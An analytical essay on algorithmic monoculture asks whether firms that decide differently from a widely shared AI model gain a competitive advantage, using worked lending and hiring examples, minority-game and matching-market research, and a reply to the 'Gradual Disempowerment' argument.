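# Does shared AI give an advantage to firms that decide differently?

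## What is the argument that shared AI favours firms that decide differently?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or AI model. Researchers borrowed the word from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. They apply it mostly to decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and have written mostly about the harm to those people. But monoculture also affects competition among firms. If every user of a model makes the same mistakes, a firm that decides by other means may be able to profit from them.

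Suppose that ten lenders all use one AI model, and that 1,000 people apply to every lender. Of these, 800 would repay. The model approves 740 of the 800 and wrongly rejects the other 60, perhaps because they are self-employed and their income looks erratic, so all ten lenders turn them down. An eleventh lender employs loan officers who read bank statements and talk to applicants. The officers are worse than the model overall, and approve only 660 of the 740 good borrowers whom the model approves. But they also approve 30 of the 60 whom it rejects. If borrowers with several offers spread themselves evenly, each of the ten lenders makes 68 good loans. The eleventh makes 90, because it gets 60 of the 660 borrowers whom every lender approves and all 30 of those whom only it approves.

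These numbers are imaginary, and they leave out borrowers who default, an important omission discussed below. Shared rejection does happen, however. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, more than chance would produce. We can't tell from these records whether those people would have been bad at the jobs, or therefore how much talent was left for another employer to hire. Individual cases are more suggestive. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm,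 which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

### Being rare and being right

In a polyculture, the opposite of a monoculture, each decision-maker uses a different algorithm. Errors are correlated when different decision-makers make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A firm that decides differently, like the eleventh lender, uses people, another AI system or a mixture of the two to make its decisions instead of the shared model.

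In what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. The selection is positive when being common helps and negative when being rare helps. A textbook example of the negative kind is *Perissodus microlepis*, a fish of Lake Tanganyika that lives by biting scales off other fish. Some have mouths that bend to the left and attack the right flank of their prey, while others have mouths that bend to the right and attack the left. Biologists expect the prey to guard the side that the more common form attacks (Lee, Kusche and Meyer, 2012, *Handed Foraging Behavior in Scale-Eating Cichlid Fish*). The rarer form then feeds better and leaves more offspring, until it is no longer rare. The shares of the two forms oscillate around 50:50.

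The advantage here comes from rarity because neither mouth is better in itself. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, argues that biologists often overlook this requirement, and gives an example from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane thought that an animal with an unusual defence against disease would do well because the defence was rare. Brisson objects that if many animals with the same defence migrated into the population, the defence would no longer be rare, but they would all be as well protected as before, because what protects them is that the disease has not adapted to the defence.

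The same test works for firms. If the eleventh lender's advantage came from its officers being better judges than the model, they would judge just as well after five rivals had hired officers like them. If the advantage came from being rare, the lender would now compete with those five rivals for the 30 borrowers it used to have alone. The diversity premium is the extra return a firm earns because its errors differ from its rivals', apart from any difference in average accuracy. In the example, the officers have an accuracy handicap, meaning they are less accurate on average than the shared model, but the lender still gets ahead on good loans.

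The analogy with fish is limited because a firm can copy a successful rival within months, whereas a fish cannot change its mouth. An advantage that takes generations to disappear in a lake might therefore do so much faster in a market.

### A reply to "Gradual Disempowerment"

The worry that competition will push firms to hand control to AI has made it more pressing to know whether firms gain an advantage by deciding differently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies have served human ends partly because they needed human labour and thought. As AI gets better at choosing investments, managing supply chains and allocating resources, they expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control, possibly until they are no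 longer competitive. They write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not," and expect the same pressures in governments and culture.

The argument from correlated errors is one possible reply to the economic part of this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers another, criticising the mechanisms in gradual scenarios. On the correlated-errors argument, AI may decide better on average, but that does not settle which firms win. As more firms delegate to the same model, fewer are left to compete for the opportunities it misses. Competition would then leave some room for firms that keep some decisions for themselves.

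The closest published statement of this argument is from Hedden and Raghavan. They write that if all of a firm's competitors rely on one algorithm that draws on a small set of information, the firm can seek out new information and find good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. They conclude that any stable monoculture must be accurate enough to deny newcomers a significant edge. They make this point in defence of monoculture, and it can also weaken the case for deciding differently. If a shared model has survived years of open competition, one natural explanation is that firms never had much to gain by leaving it. The newcomer also need not rely on human judgment, since Hedden and Raghavan have "novel algorithms" in mind.

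Even if the reply is completely right, much of the original worry remains. Kulveit and colleagues list other incentives to adopt AI besides better decisions: it works without fatigue, developers can copy it for the cost of the computing, and it carries few of the taxes and regulations that come with employees. A diversity premium would have to be large enough to outweigh those savings. They also expect firms to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. This seems to me a bigger problem for the reply, because few people might still have the skills to earn a premium for human judgement.

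### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. Firms use the same models. They may buy from one vendor, or from several whose models are nearly identical. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 60% of the Fortune 100 using the hiring algorithms of a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. A shared vendor is still not quite a shared model: of the 555 pymetrics models in their data, only 42 served more than one company.

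2. The models' errors coincide. This is trivial if the model is literally the same, and an empirical matter if it is not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance, and the more accurate models were more alike in their errors. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models from ten companies choose between job applicants. All ten rejected 5.6% of applicants when the researchers used the raw versions of the models, and 17.3% when they used the versions that developers had trained further for practical use. Some of that agreement is probably good judgement, since the further training also made the models better at weighing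 skills and qualifications.

3. What a firm gains depends on what its rivals do. The payoff has to be a rival one, which shrinks when others make the same choice: one candidate, one patent, one underpriced share. A factory that predicts when its own machines will break down saves the same repair bill whatever other factories predict, and gets no premium for predicting it in an unusual way.

4. The differently deciding firm is right often enough when the others are wrong. Being different is easy (a coin toss is different), and being different in the right places is hard. People make correlated errors too. Hedden and Raghavan point to research in which hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and a model trained on such managers' past choices could well overlook the same people they do. Then there are the defaults. Say that the model rightly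 turns down 180 of the 200 applicants in the lending example who would not repay. The people whom all ten rivals rejected then include three bad borrowers for every good one, and any bad borrower whom only the eleventh lender approves is the eleventh lender's alone. If one default costs as much as ten good loans earn, three extra defaults wipe out its lead of 22 good loans.

5. The firm survives until this pays. An accuracy handicap costs money on every ordinary decision, while a good hire or a good loan can take years to prove itself. In the meantime the owners may lose patience, or the vendor may correct the model.

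6. The source of the difference is human.

If the first five premises held, they would show that firms profit from deciding differently. But a firm could do that by running an unusual AI system, or by giving a common one information that no other firm has. Only the sixth premise makes the argument a reply to a worry about human control.

Some evidence suggests that people are a better source of variety than AI models. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as to name a city. In one version, they rewarded participants for giving a different answer from a partner of their own kind. In that version, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairing different models, or telling a model to write a long list and pick from it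 at random, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The task was very different from hiring or lending, though, because any city was an acceptable answer. The experiment therefore measured how well people and models can differ, but could not measure whether they can differ and still be right.

The argument depends on all six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. This is only a rough guide, because most of the premises are matters of degree and will hold better in some markets than in others.

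### Social benefit, private incentive and relative advantage

Three claims about variety often get mixed up: that society gains when firms decide differently, that a firm does better by differing than it would by joining the rest, and that a firm that differs does better than its rivals. All three are true in the lending example, which is partly why they are easy to confuse, but only some stay true when the officers find fewer of the 60 overlooked borrowers. The table ignores defaults and varies only the number of these borrowers the officers find.

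| Overlooked good borrowers the eleventh lender finds | Its good loans | Its good loans had it used the model | Good loans of each rival | Good loans in the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 67 | 68 | 770 |
| 8 | 68 | 67 | 68 | 748 |
| 5 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 745 |

If all eleven lenders had used the model, the market would have made 740 good loans. A lender that finds only five of the overlooked borrowers therefore still helps five people get loans they deserve, but it would have done better itself by using the model like everyone else. If it finds eight, it has a slight reason to differ but is still not ahead of any other lender.

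Much of the research on monoculture concerns the first claim. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define social welfare as the sum of all employers' gains. They prove that two firms can each find it rational to adopt a shared algorithm even though both would be better off if neither did. So firms may not choose variety even when it would benefit everyone. The benefit to society also depends on the market. Hedden and Raghavan observe that when the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture and polyculture leave the same number of people without one, so the benefit of variety in hiring would come from better choices of whom to hire, not from more people being hired.

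The second claim is about incentives, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also contains a version of it, in which two firms hire in turn from the same pool. Under a condition that Kleinberg and Raghavan specify, the firm that hires second does better with an independent ranking of the candidates than with a copy of its rival's, provided that the two rankings are equally accurate. The second firm therefore has a reason to differ, but differing does not put it ahead of its rival, which has already had first pick.

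Only the second and third claims matter to the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". Managers will choose to differ only if they expect to gain from it. Rivals can drive a firm out of business if it falls too far behind, although a firm that trails slightly and covers its costs can last a long time. A benefit to society doesn't help the firm gain or survive unless a government or someone else pays for it.

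## When does it pay to decide differently from rivals?

Suppose ten firms compete for a prize worth 1, which is split equally among those that choose correctly. For example, each firm might pick one design for a new kind of product, and those that pick the design customers want share the profit. Nine of the firms use the same model, which is right 90% of the time. The tenth, the lone firm, decides for itself and is right only 60% of the time. Its errors are independent of the model's, so it is also right in 60% of the cases the model gets wrong.

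| What happens | Chance | Lone firm gets | Each of the nine gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the shared model is right | 0.36 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Only the lone firm is right | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone is wrong | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.114 | 0.094 |

The lone firm is wrong four times as often as its rivals but earns about a fifth more than each of them. If it had also used the model, all ten firms would have earned 0.09, so it gains by differing. Its rivals gain a little too, because they no longer share the prize with it when they are right and it is wrong.

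More than half of the lone firm's income comes from the 6% of contests that it wins alone. Over ten contests, though, it has a 54% chance of never winning alone. If that happens, it will on average have earned little more than half as much as each rival, and its owners could easily conclude that it is badly run.

### How good does the lone firm have to be?

When everyone is right, every firm gets the same, and when everyone is wrong, no firm gets anything. Neither case affects who is ahead. What matters is *a*, the chance that only the lone firm is right, and *b*, the chance that only the shared model is right. In the first case the lone firm takes the whole prize, and in the second the *n* firms on the model have to split it. So the lone firm's edge over each rival is

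*a* − *b*/*n*

which in the example is 0.06 − 0.36/9 = 0.02. With a single rival, *n* is 1 and the edge is just the difference in accuracy between the two firms. A firm with one rival can therefore get ahead only by being better, however unusual its mistakes are.

Rearranging the formula separates the diversity premium from the loss due to lower accuracy. If *h* is the accuracy handicap, then *b* = *a* + *h*, and the edge becomes *a*(*n* − 1)/*n* − *h*/*n*. In the example, the premium is 0.053 and the handicap of 0.3 reduces the edge by 0.033. The lone firm is ahead whenever *a* is greater than *h*/(*n* − 1), which is 3.75% here. Since the model errs on 10% of cases, the lone firm has to be right on more than 37.5% of those.

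That is easy if its errors are independent of the model's, but they may not be. Suppose the lone firm is still right 60% of the time overall, but tends to err on the same cases as the model and gets only 20% of the model's misses right. It then earns 0.078 against its rivals' 0.094. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but it now trails its rivals instead of leading them because it is right less often when they err.

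If the errors are independent, and the shared model is right with probability *p*, the lone firm breaks even when its own accuracy is

*p* / (*p* + *n*(1 − *p*))

For deciding differently to pay, the lone firm's odds of being right must be at least the model's odds divided by the number of firms using the model. If nine firms use a model that is right 90% of the time, the model's odds are 9 to 1, so the lone firm needs even odds, or a 50% chance of being right. If the model is right 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1, so the lone firm needs odds of 11 to 1, or about a 92% chance.

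| Accuracy of the shared model | Break-even with 1 rival | With 3 rivals | With 9 rivals | With 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 91% |

A firm that decides differently has much less to gain when the shared model is better, and more to gain when more rivals use it. These effects could roughly cancel out if a model attracts users by being good. The assumption that errors are independent is also least plausible in the bottom rows, because the few cases that a very good model gets wrong are likely to be hard for anyone.

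A firm has to pass these thresholds to get ahead of its rivals. The threshold for doing better than it would by joining them is slightly lower, because joining would add one more firm to share with. For this, *a* only has to exceed *b*/(*n* + 1), which in the example means an accuracy of about 47%. A firm that is right 48% of the time does better by deciding differently than by joining the other nine, but it still trails them.

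The 50% threshold is also a reason to doubt the example, since with only two options a firm could reach it by tossing a coin. A coin toss is enough because a wrong choice costs nothing beyond the missed prize. If every wrong choice also costs an amount *c*, the lone firm's lead shrinks by *c* times its accuracy handicap. Its lead of 0.02 is gone once *c* reaches one-fifteenth of the prize, and real mistakes often cost more than that.

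### What happens when other firms follow

A lead like this gives other firms a reason to copy it. The next table shows what the ten firms earn if more of them leave the shared model. In every row except the last, each independent firm is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of everyone else's.

| Firms off the shared model | Each of them earns | Each firm on the model earns |
|---|---|---|
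| None | – | 0.090 |
| One | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Two, deciding separately | 0.0984 | 0.0984 |
| Three, deciding separately | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Two, using the same second system | 0.084 | 0.099 |

A second firm gains by leaving the model, because its earnings rise from 0.094 to 0.0984. A third firm's would fall from 0.0984 to 0.090, so it stays. The market settles with two independent firms and eight on the model, all earning the same. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, and it meets Brisson's test because the independents decide equally well in every row and earn less only because there are more of them. The market therefore has lasting room for firms that decide differently, but once it settles they earn no more than the others. The number of independents it can support depends on accuracy. If they could match the model's 90%, every firm would gain by leaving.

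In the last row, two firms move to the same second system, perhaps one from a rival AI vendor. They duplicate each other's wins and end up with less than if no firm had left the shared one. Whether people or a second AI system would be the better alternative is a question for later, but either works much less well once another firm has chosen it.

### The same firms under other payoffs

So far, the winners have always split the prize. If the nine firms stay at 90% and the lone firm at 60%, changing how the market pays gives very different results.

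| What the market pays | Lone firm | Each of the nine | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to every firm that is right | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 1, split among the firms that are right | 0.114 | 0.094 | +0.020 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 for a wrong choice | 0.074 | 0.084 | −0.010 |
| 1 to a firm only if no other firm is right | 0.06 | 0 | +0.060 |
| 1 to every firm that chooses as most firms do (two options) | 0.58 | 1 | −0.42 |

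Many competitive decisions resemble the split prize. If several firms go after the same patent or job candidate and luck decides between them, each gets on average what it would have got by sharing. Hiring also has complications, such as who chooses first, that need separate models. The fourth row fits markets where firms that sell the same thing compete on price until none makes a profit.

Raghavan (2024) analysed both cases in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. In his model, several producers each use an AI tool to make one item, such as an advertisement or an illustration. The more producers make the same item, the less each gets for it. His simplest example has two producers and two possible items, worth 3 and 2. If both make the better item, they split its value and get 1.5 each. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing, each makes the better item 80% of the time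 and they average 1.8. They would average 1.9 if both made it only 60% of the time, but then each could gain by making it more often.

Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. More producers, or a harsher penalty for duplication, lead to more variety, though never more than is best for everyone together. He also proves that any imperfect tool can lose some of its users to another tool once there are enough producers. For these proofs, he assumes that users can make a tool's output more or less varied but can't change how it ranks answers, so a producer who wants a substantially different answer has to switch tools.

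Raghavan then tested the theory on Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players usually score only if nobody else gives the same answer, but in his main runs, players who gave the same valid answer split the point. Six small language models played 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh judged whether their answers were valid. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 68%. Phi did better with more players, and when up to 15 players could choose between the two models, a clear majority chose Phi in equilibrium. Llama's first answer was usually good, but when he adjusted it to give more varied answers, many of the new ones were wrong. Phi had more valid answers to draw on. For every pair of the six models, both kept some users once there were enough players.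 In a similar experiment, in which four image generators competed to match app icons, models that were worse on average could also keep some users.

Raghavan concludes that competitive markets select for diverse AI models, and that AI is unlikely to keep making products more alike where markets reward novelty. This is good support for the idea that the most accurate tool won't necessarily take the whole market. It is weaker support for the idea that a lone firm generally gains by deciding differently, because a wrong answer in Scattergories loses only the point. The models were also small and are now old. All of the variety came from choosing another AI model, so the result doesn't support the premise that the difference has to be human.

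### Crowded choices

When many firms act on the same advice, they sometimes reduce the total gain as well as splitting it. If a shared model correctly finds that a stock is 10% underpriced, the first nine firms to buy may push its price up by 12% before the tenth buys. The tenth then overpays and loses money, even though the model's estimate was right.

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. In the model, 100 people each decide every week whether to go to the bar, knowing only how many went in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. No forecast can stay right if everybody shares it: "If all believe few will go, all will go." Arthur simulated people with different sets of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average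 of the last four weeks", and had each person follow whichever of their rules had lately been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating around an average of 60.

If all 100 people used one rule, either everyone would come or no one would, and a person who did the opposite would make the better choice every time. That person would need to know only what the others were about to do, and nothing about the bar. In the ten-firm example, the lone firm had to be right about the world when its rivals were wrong, but here a firm can profit just by predicting what its rivals will do.

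Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to what researchers now call the minority game. Players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, treats the two sides as buying and selling, which makes the game a simple model of a market. It cautions that some of the game's assumptions about behaviour may not hold in real markets.

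Recent AI models can crowd like this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna one job each to submit to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 chose A. The ten that A turned away then all chose B, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. A single agent that chose B at the start would have been certain of a place, instead of having a 6 in 16 chance at A.

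Ezaki and colleagues also found a simple remedy in the same experiments. When they gave each agent its own number, without saying what it was for, agents running on two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out across the servers and completed more jobs. Copies of one model can therefore stop crowding each other without human judgement, at least when all that matters is not choosing the same thing.

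Firms that buy AI models from different vendors may still make correlated decisions. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on very small models from three families competed for a limited resource. When there was room for fewer than half of them, agents that used varied models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than agents that tossed weighted coins. As the varied agents learned, their choices began to move together in groups that included different model families. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a related experiment with three or four agents. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with roughly 26% to 31% for weighted coins. The runs with large and small models also differed in other ways, so size may not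 be the cause.

### Lending to people whom others rejected

Lenders compete for borrowers, who usually take only one of the loans on offer, but a lender that approves applicants whom all its rivals reject runs an extra risk, because most of those applicants were rejected for good reason. Economists call this a winner's curse, by analogy with auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) gave the first empirical evidence of it in lending. Rejected applicants can apply at other banks, which worsens the pool that every bank draws from. As this would predict, newer banks and banks in more competitive markets wrote off more loans.

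Shaffer also discusses how common filters, such as commercial credit-scoring models, soften the curse. In the earlier example of ten lenders, the shared model leaves a rejected pool of 60 good borrowers and 180 bad ones, and ten rejections by that model give no more information about a borrower than one. If the lenders instead used separate models, each as accurate as the shared one but with independent errors, the applicants rejected by two of them would include about four or five good borrowers for every 162 bad ones, and those rejected by all ten would include practically none. A lender that decides differently therefore has more good borrowers to find in a monoculture than in a polyculture.

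If one default costs as much as ten good loans earn, a lone lender can profit from the rejected pool only if its officers approve good borrowers there at more than 30 times the rate at which they approve bad ones. The shared model's ratio is about nine across all applicants, and the officers have to do much better than that on the people who were hardest to classify with the model. A lender that charges more interest can succeed with a lower ratio. If a default costs only as much as two good loans earn, a ratio of six is enough. In ordinary lending, though, a lone lender probably needs information that the model doesn't have, not just a different opinion.

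### Separate payoffs, and markets where sameness pays

Many of a firm's decisions, like the factory's forecasts of its own breakdowns, don't involve a prize that rivals could take. The lone firm's edge is then the difference between its accuracy and its rivals', so it should use the most accurate system it can get. But payoffs that were separate can start to depend on what others do. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. It doesn't matter if two of them set the same problems, until one puts the solutions online and the other's students find them.

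In other markets, firms do better by matching their rivals. A maker of accessories does better using the same charging plug as everybody else, even if another plug is better. Pricing is a less obvious example. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each uses an algorithm to guess whether a customer would pay the full price or needs a discount. If both charge the full price, they split the customers who are willing to pay it. If only one does, most of these customers go to its cheaper rival. Charging the full price is therefore safer for a firm if its rival's algorithm makes the same guess, even if that guess is wrong.

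There is a force in the other direction, because a firm that offers a discount would rather be the only one. Which force wins depends on how closely customers compare prices. Let *R* be the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one, and *θ* the share of customers willing to pay the full price. Jo and colleagues prove that two firms that follow their algorithms earn more from correlated errors if, when the two prices differ, a willing customer pays the higher one with a probability below

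(*Rθ* − 1) / (2*θ*(*R* − 1))

If a full-price sale earns three times as much as a discounted one, and 75% of customers would pay the full price, this comes to about 42%. Firms then prefer correlated errors unless customers hardly compare prices.

The preference can be strong enough to outweigh accuracy. With the same numbers, if a willing customer pays the higher of two prices only 10% of the time, two firms that share an algorithm with 60% accuracy earn 0.90 each per customer. The unit is the profit on a discounted sale. If one firm switches to an independent algorithm that is just as accurate, both drop to 0.79. To earn 0.90 again with independent algorithms, both firms would need an accuracy of about 71% (Jo and colleagues put the figure at 72%).

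Jo and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real algorithms by having two imaginary firms use Californian census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Each firm could choose between a more accurate method and a simpler one whose errors were more alike across firms. When customers were sensitive to price and full-price sales were much more profitable, both firms earned more if both used the simpler method. This was a simplified market with two sellers, and nobody has yet shown that real firms choose pricing algorithms for this reason. Jo and colleagues argue that if a firm deliberately chose a less accurate model to match a competitor, American courts could treat that as evidence of collusion.

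## What do models of shared hiring algorithms predict for a firm that opts out?

In the contests above, a firm that chose wrongly got nothing. In hiring, a firm that misses its first choice still hires someone, and how good that person is depends on who chose earlier and which ranking they used. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled this with two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms but that neither can see. Each firm uses either a private ranking of the candidates, which Kleinberg and Raghavan call a human evaluator, or an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

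If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own ranking instead, it will often get its first choice, because its rival may have hired someone else. But in that case an equally good judge has passed over the firm's favourite, which is evidence against that candidate and makes the gain less clear.

The first of Kleinberg and Raghavan's two conditions, "preference for the first position", is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. They prove that the firm hiring second prefers an independent ranking of equal accuracy to sharing the first firm's ranking exactly when this condition holds. The other condition, "preference for weaker competition", is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less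 accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

### Why both firms may adopt an algorithm that makes them worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm will adopt whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people if neither adopted it.

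The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, that firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. But by the second condition, it would do better with its own evaluator if the rival also used one, because the rival would be a weaker competitor. So at this point both firms would be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower.

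The conditions are plausible but don't always hold. With three candidates, they hold if the errors in the rankings follow a normal distribution. With 15 candidates and errors that are more often extreme (a Laplace distribution), a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, independence makes no difference, and a firm always does best with the most accurate ranking available. So the benefit of an independent ranking depends on what kind of errors people and algorithms make, even when that ranking is as accurate as the algorithm's.

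### An example with three candidates

Suppose that candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. To describe imperfect rankings, Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair multiplies its probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. (They write φ the other way up, so that 0.5 here is 2 in their paper.) At φ = 0.5, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

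| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% |

The algorithm ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time. If both firms use this algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a candidate worth 1.429 on average, and the second gets one worth 1. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so each averages 1.214.

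If one firm uses its own equally accurate ranking, the first hire is still worth 1.429. The value of the second hire depends on which candidate the first firm took. If A was hired, the second firm correctly prefers B to C two-thirds of the time and gets 0.667 on average. It gets 1.524 if B was hired and 1.667 if C was. Weighted by how often each case happens, the second hire is worth 1.054 on average. The firm that opted out now averages 1.241, which is 2.2% more than before.

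The firm's rival also averages 1.241. When the rival hires second, it also chooses from a pool after a firm with a different ranking has picked, so it gains exactly as much. If the two rankings are equally accurate, a firm therefore has a reason to opt out, but doing so gives it no advantage over its rival.

The next table keeps the private ranking at 57.1% and improves the algorithm.

| How often the algorithm ranks the best candidate first | Each firm, if both use it | Firm that opts out | Its rival, still on the algorithm | Each firm, if neither uses it |
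|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.1% | 1.214 | 1.241 | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| 58% | 1.221 | 1.237 | 1.253 | 1.241 |
| 59.3% | 1.231 | 1.231 | 1.269 | 1.241 |
| 60% | 1.237 | 1.228 | 1.279 | 1.241 |
| 70% | 1.313 | 1.181 | 1.403 | 1.241 |

A firm gains nothing from opting out once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 59.3% of the time, just over two percentage points more often than the firm's own ranking does.

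When the algorithm's figure is 58%, opting out still benefits the firm that does it, but it benefits the rival about twice as much, so each would rather the other did it. At 60%, both firms use the algorithm and average 1.237, although they would average 1.241 if neither did. This is the paradox in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. Here it occurs only between 59.3% and about 60.5%, and it lowers the firms' average by less than 1%. Above that range, both firms do better with the algorithm than they would if neither used it. At 70%, a firm that opts out loses a tenth of the value of its hires and falls well behind its rival.

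The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one example with normally distributed errors, two firms using the algorithm do about 4% worse than they would with human evaluators. In another, three firms each average 0.551 with the algorithm and would average 0.552 without it.

### What a third firm changes

The second of those examples has four candidates, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one of the three firms replaces the algorithm with its own equally accurate ranking, its average rises from 0.551 to about 0.565, while the averages of the two firms that stay rise only to 0.554. The firm that opts out now gets ahead by about 2%, because the other two still compete with each other for the same people and so share the benefit of its absence. The formula for the ten-firm example gave the same pattern, in which the diversity premium adds nothing to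 a firm's lead over a single rival but adds more as the number of rivals grows.

Whether a firm should opt out also depends on when it hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five firms that hire from six candidates in a known order. The first firm should always use the more accurate ranking, since nobody has chosen before it. If the algorithm is only slightly better than the evaluators, the other four should all opt out. If it is much better, all five should use it. In between, the pattern is irregular, and the third firm may opt out while the fourth does not. If well-paid, famous employers in effect choose first, less attractive employers may, in this model, have more reason to evaluate candidates without the shared algorithm.

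### A market with many firms

Independent evaluation can have a much larger effect when there are many firms than in these small examples. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which applicants have different favourite firms and outnumber the jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. This error is the same at every firm in a monoculture and independent across firms in a polyculture.

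Peng and Garg assume that the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In their model, every firm therefore sets the same cutoff, makes offers to everybody who scores above it, and lets applicants pick their favourite offer. An applicant in a monoculture has one score and gets a job if it is above the cutoff, while an applicant in a polyculture gets a job if their highest score at any firm is above it. The same number of people find work in both, so the cutoff is higher in a polyculture.

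Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, a polyculture hires almost exactly the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. This holds even though a polyculture relies on each applicant's luckiest score. They compare it to giving students many tests. Each student's best result would show who is more able, just as the average would, because with enough tests everybody gets about the same amount of luck, and the remaining difference is ability. A monoculture has only one test, so it makes the same mistakes however many firms there are. With enough firms, a polyculture therefore hires better people even if each firm's own evaluation is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

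This result is about all firms together and doesn't directly show what one firm would gain by opting out, but that can be worked out from Peng and Garg's main illustration. In it, 25 firms have 20 openings each, and 1,000 people apply to every firm. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the errors in estimating them are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If all the firms share an algorithm, their hires are worth 0.67 on average, compared with 0.75 if they hired the best 500 people.

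Suppose one firm evaluates applicants independently, with errors the same size as the algorithm's. Its hires are worth about 0.80 on average, while those of the other 24 firms stay at about 0.67. The lone firm even beats 0.75, the highest average all the firms could reach together. About half of the applicants have no other offer, and the firm needs only 20 people, so it can hire just those it rates highest. Its errors could be spread three and a half times as widely as the algorithm's before it lost its lead.

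This is by far the most favourable result for opting out in any of these hiring models. It depends on the generous assumptions that the firm evaluates all 1,000 applicants for its 20 openings and that its errors are independent of the algorithm's and never very large.

### What happens when large errors are common

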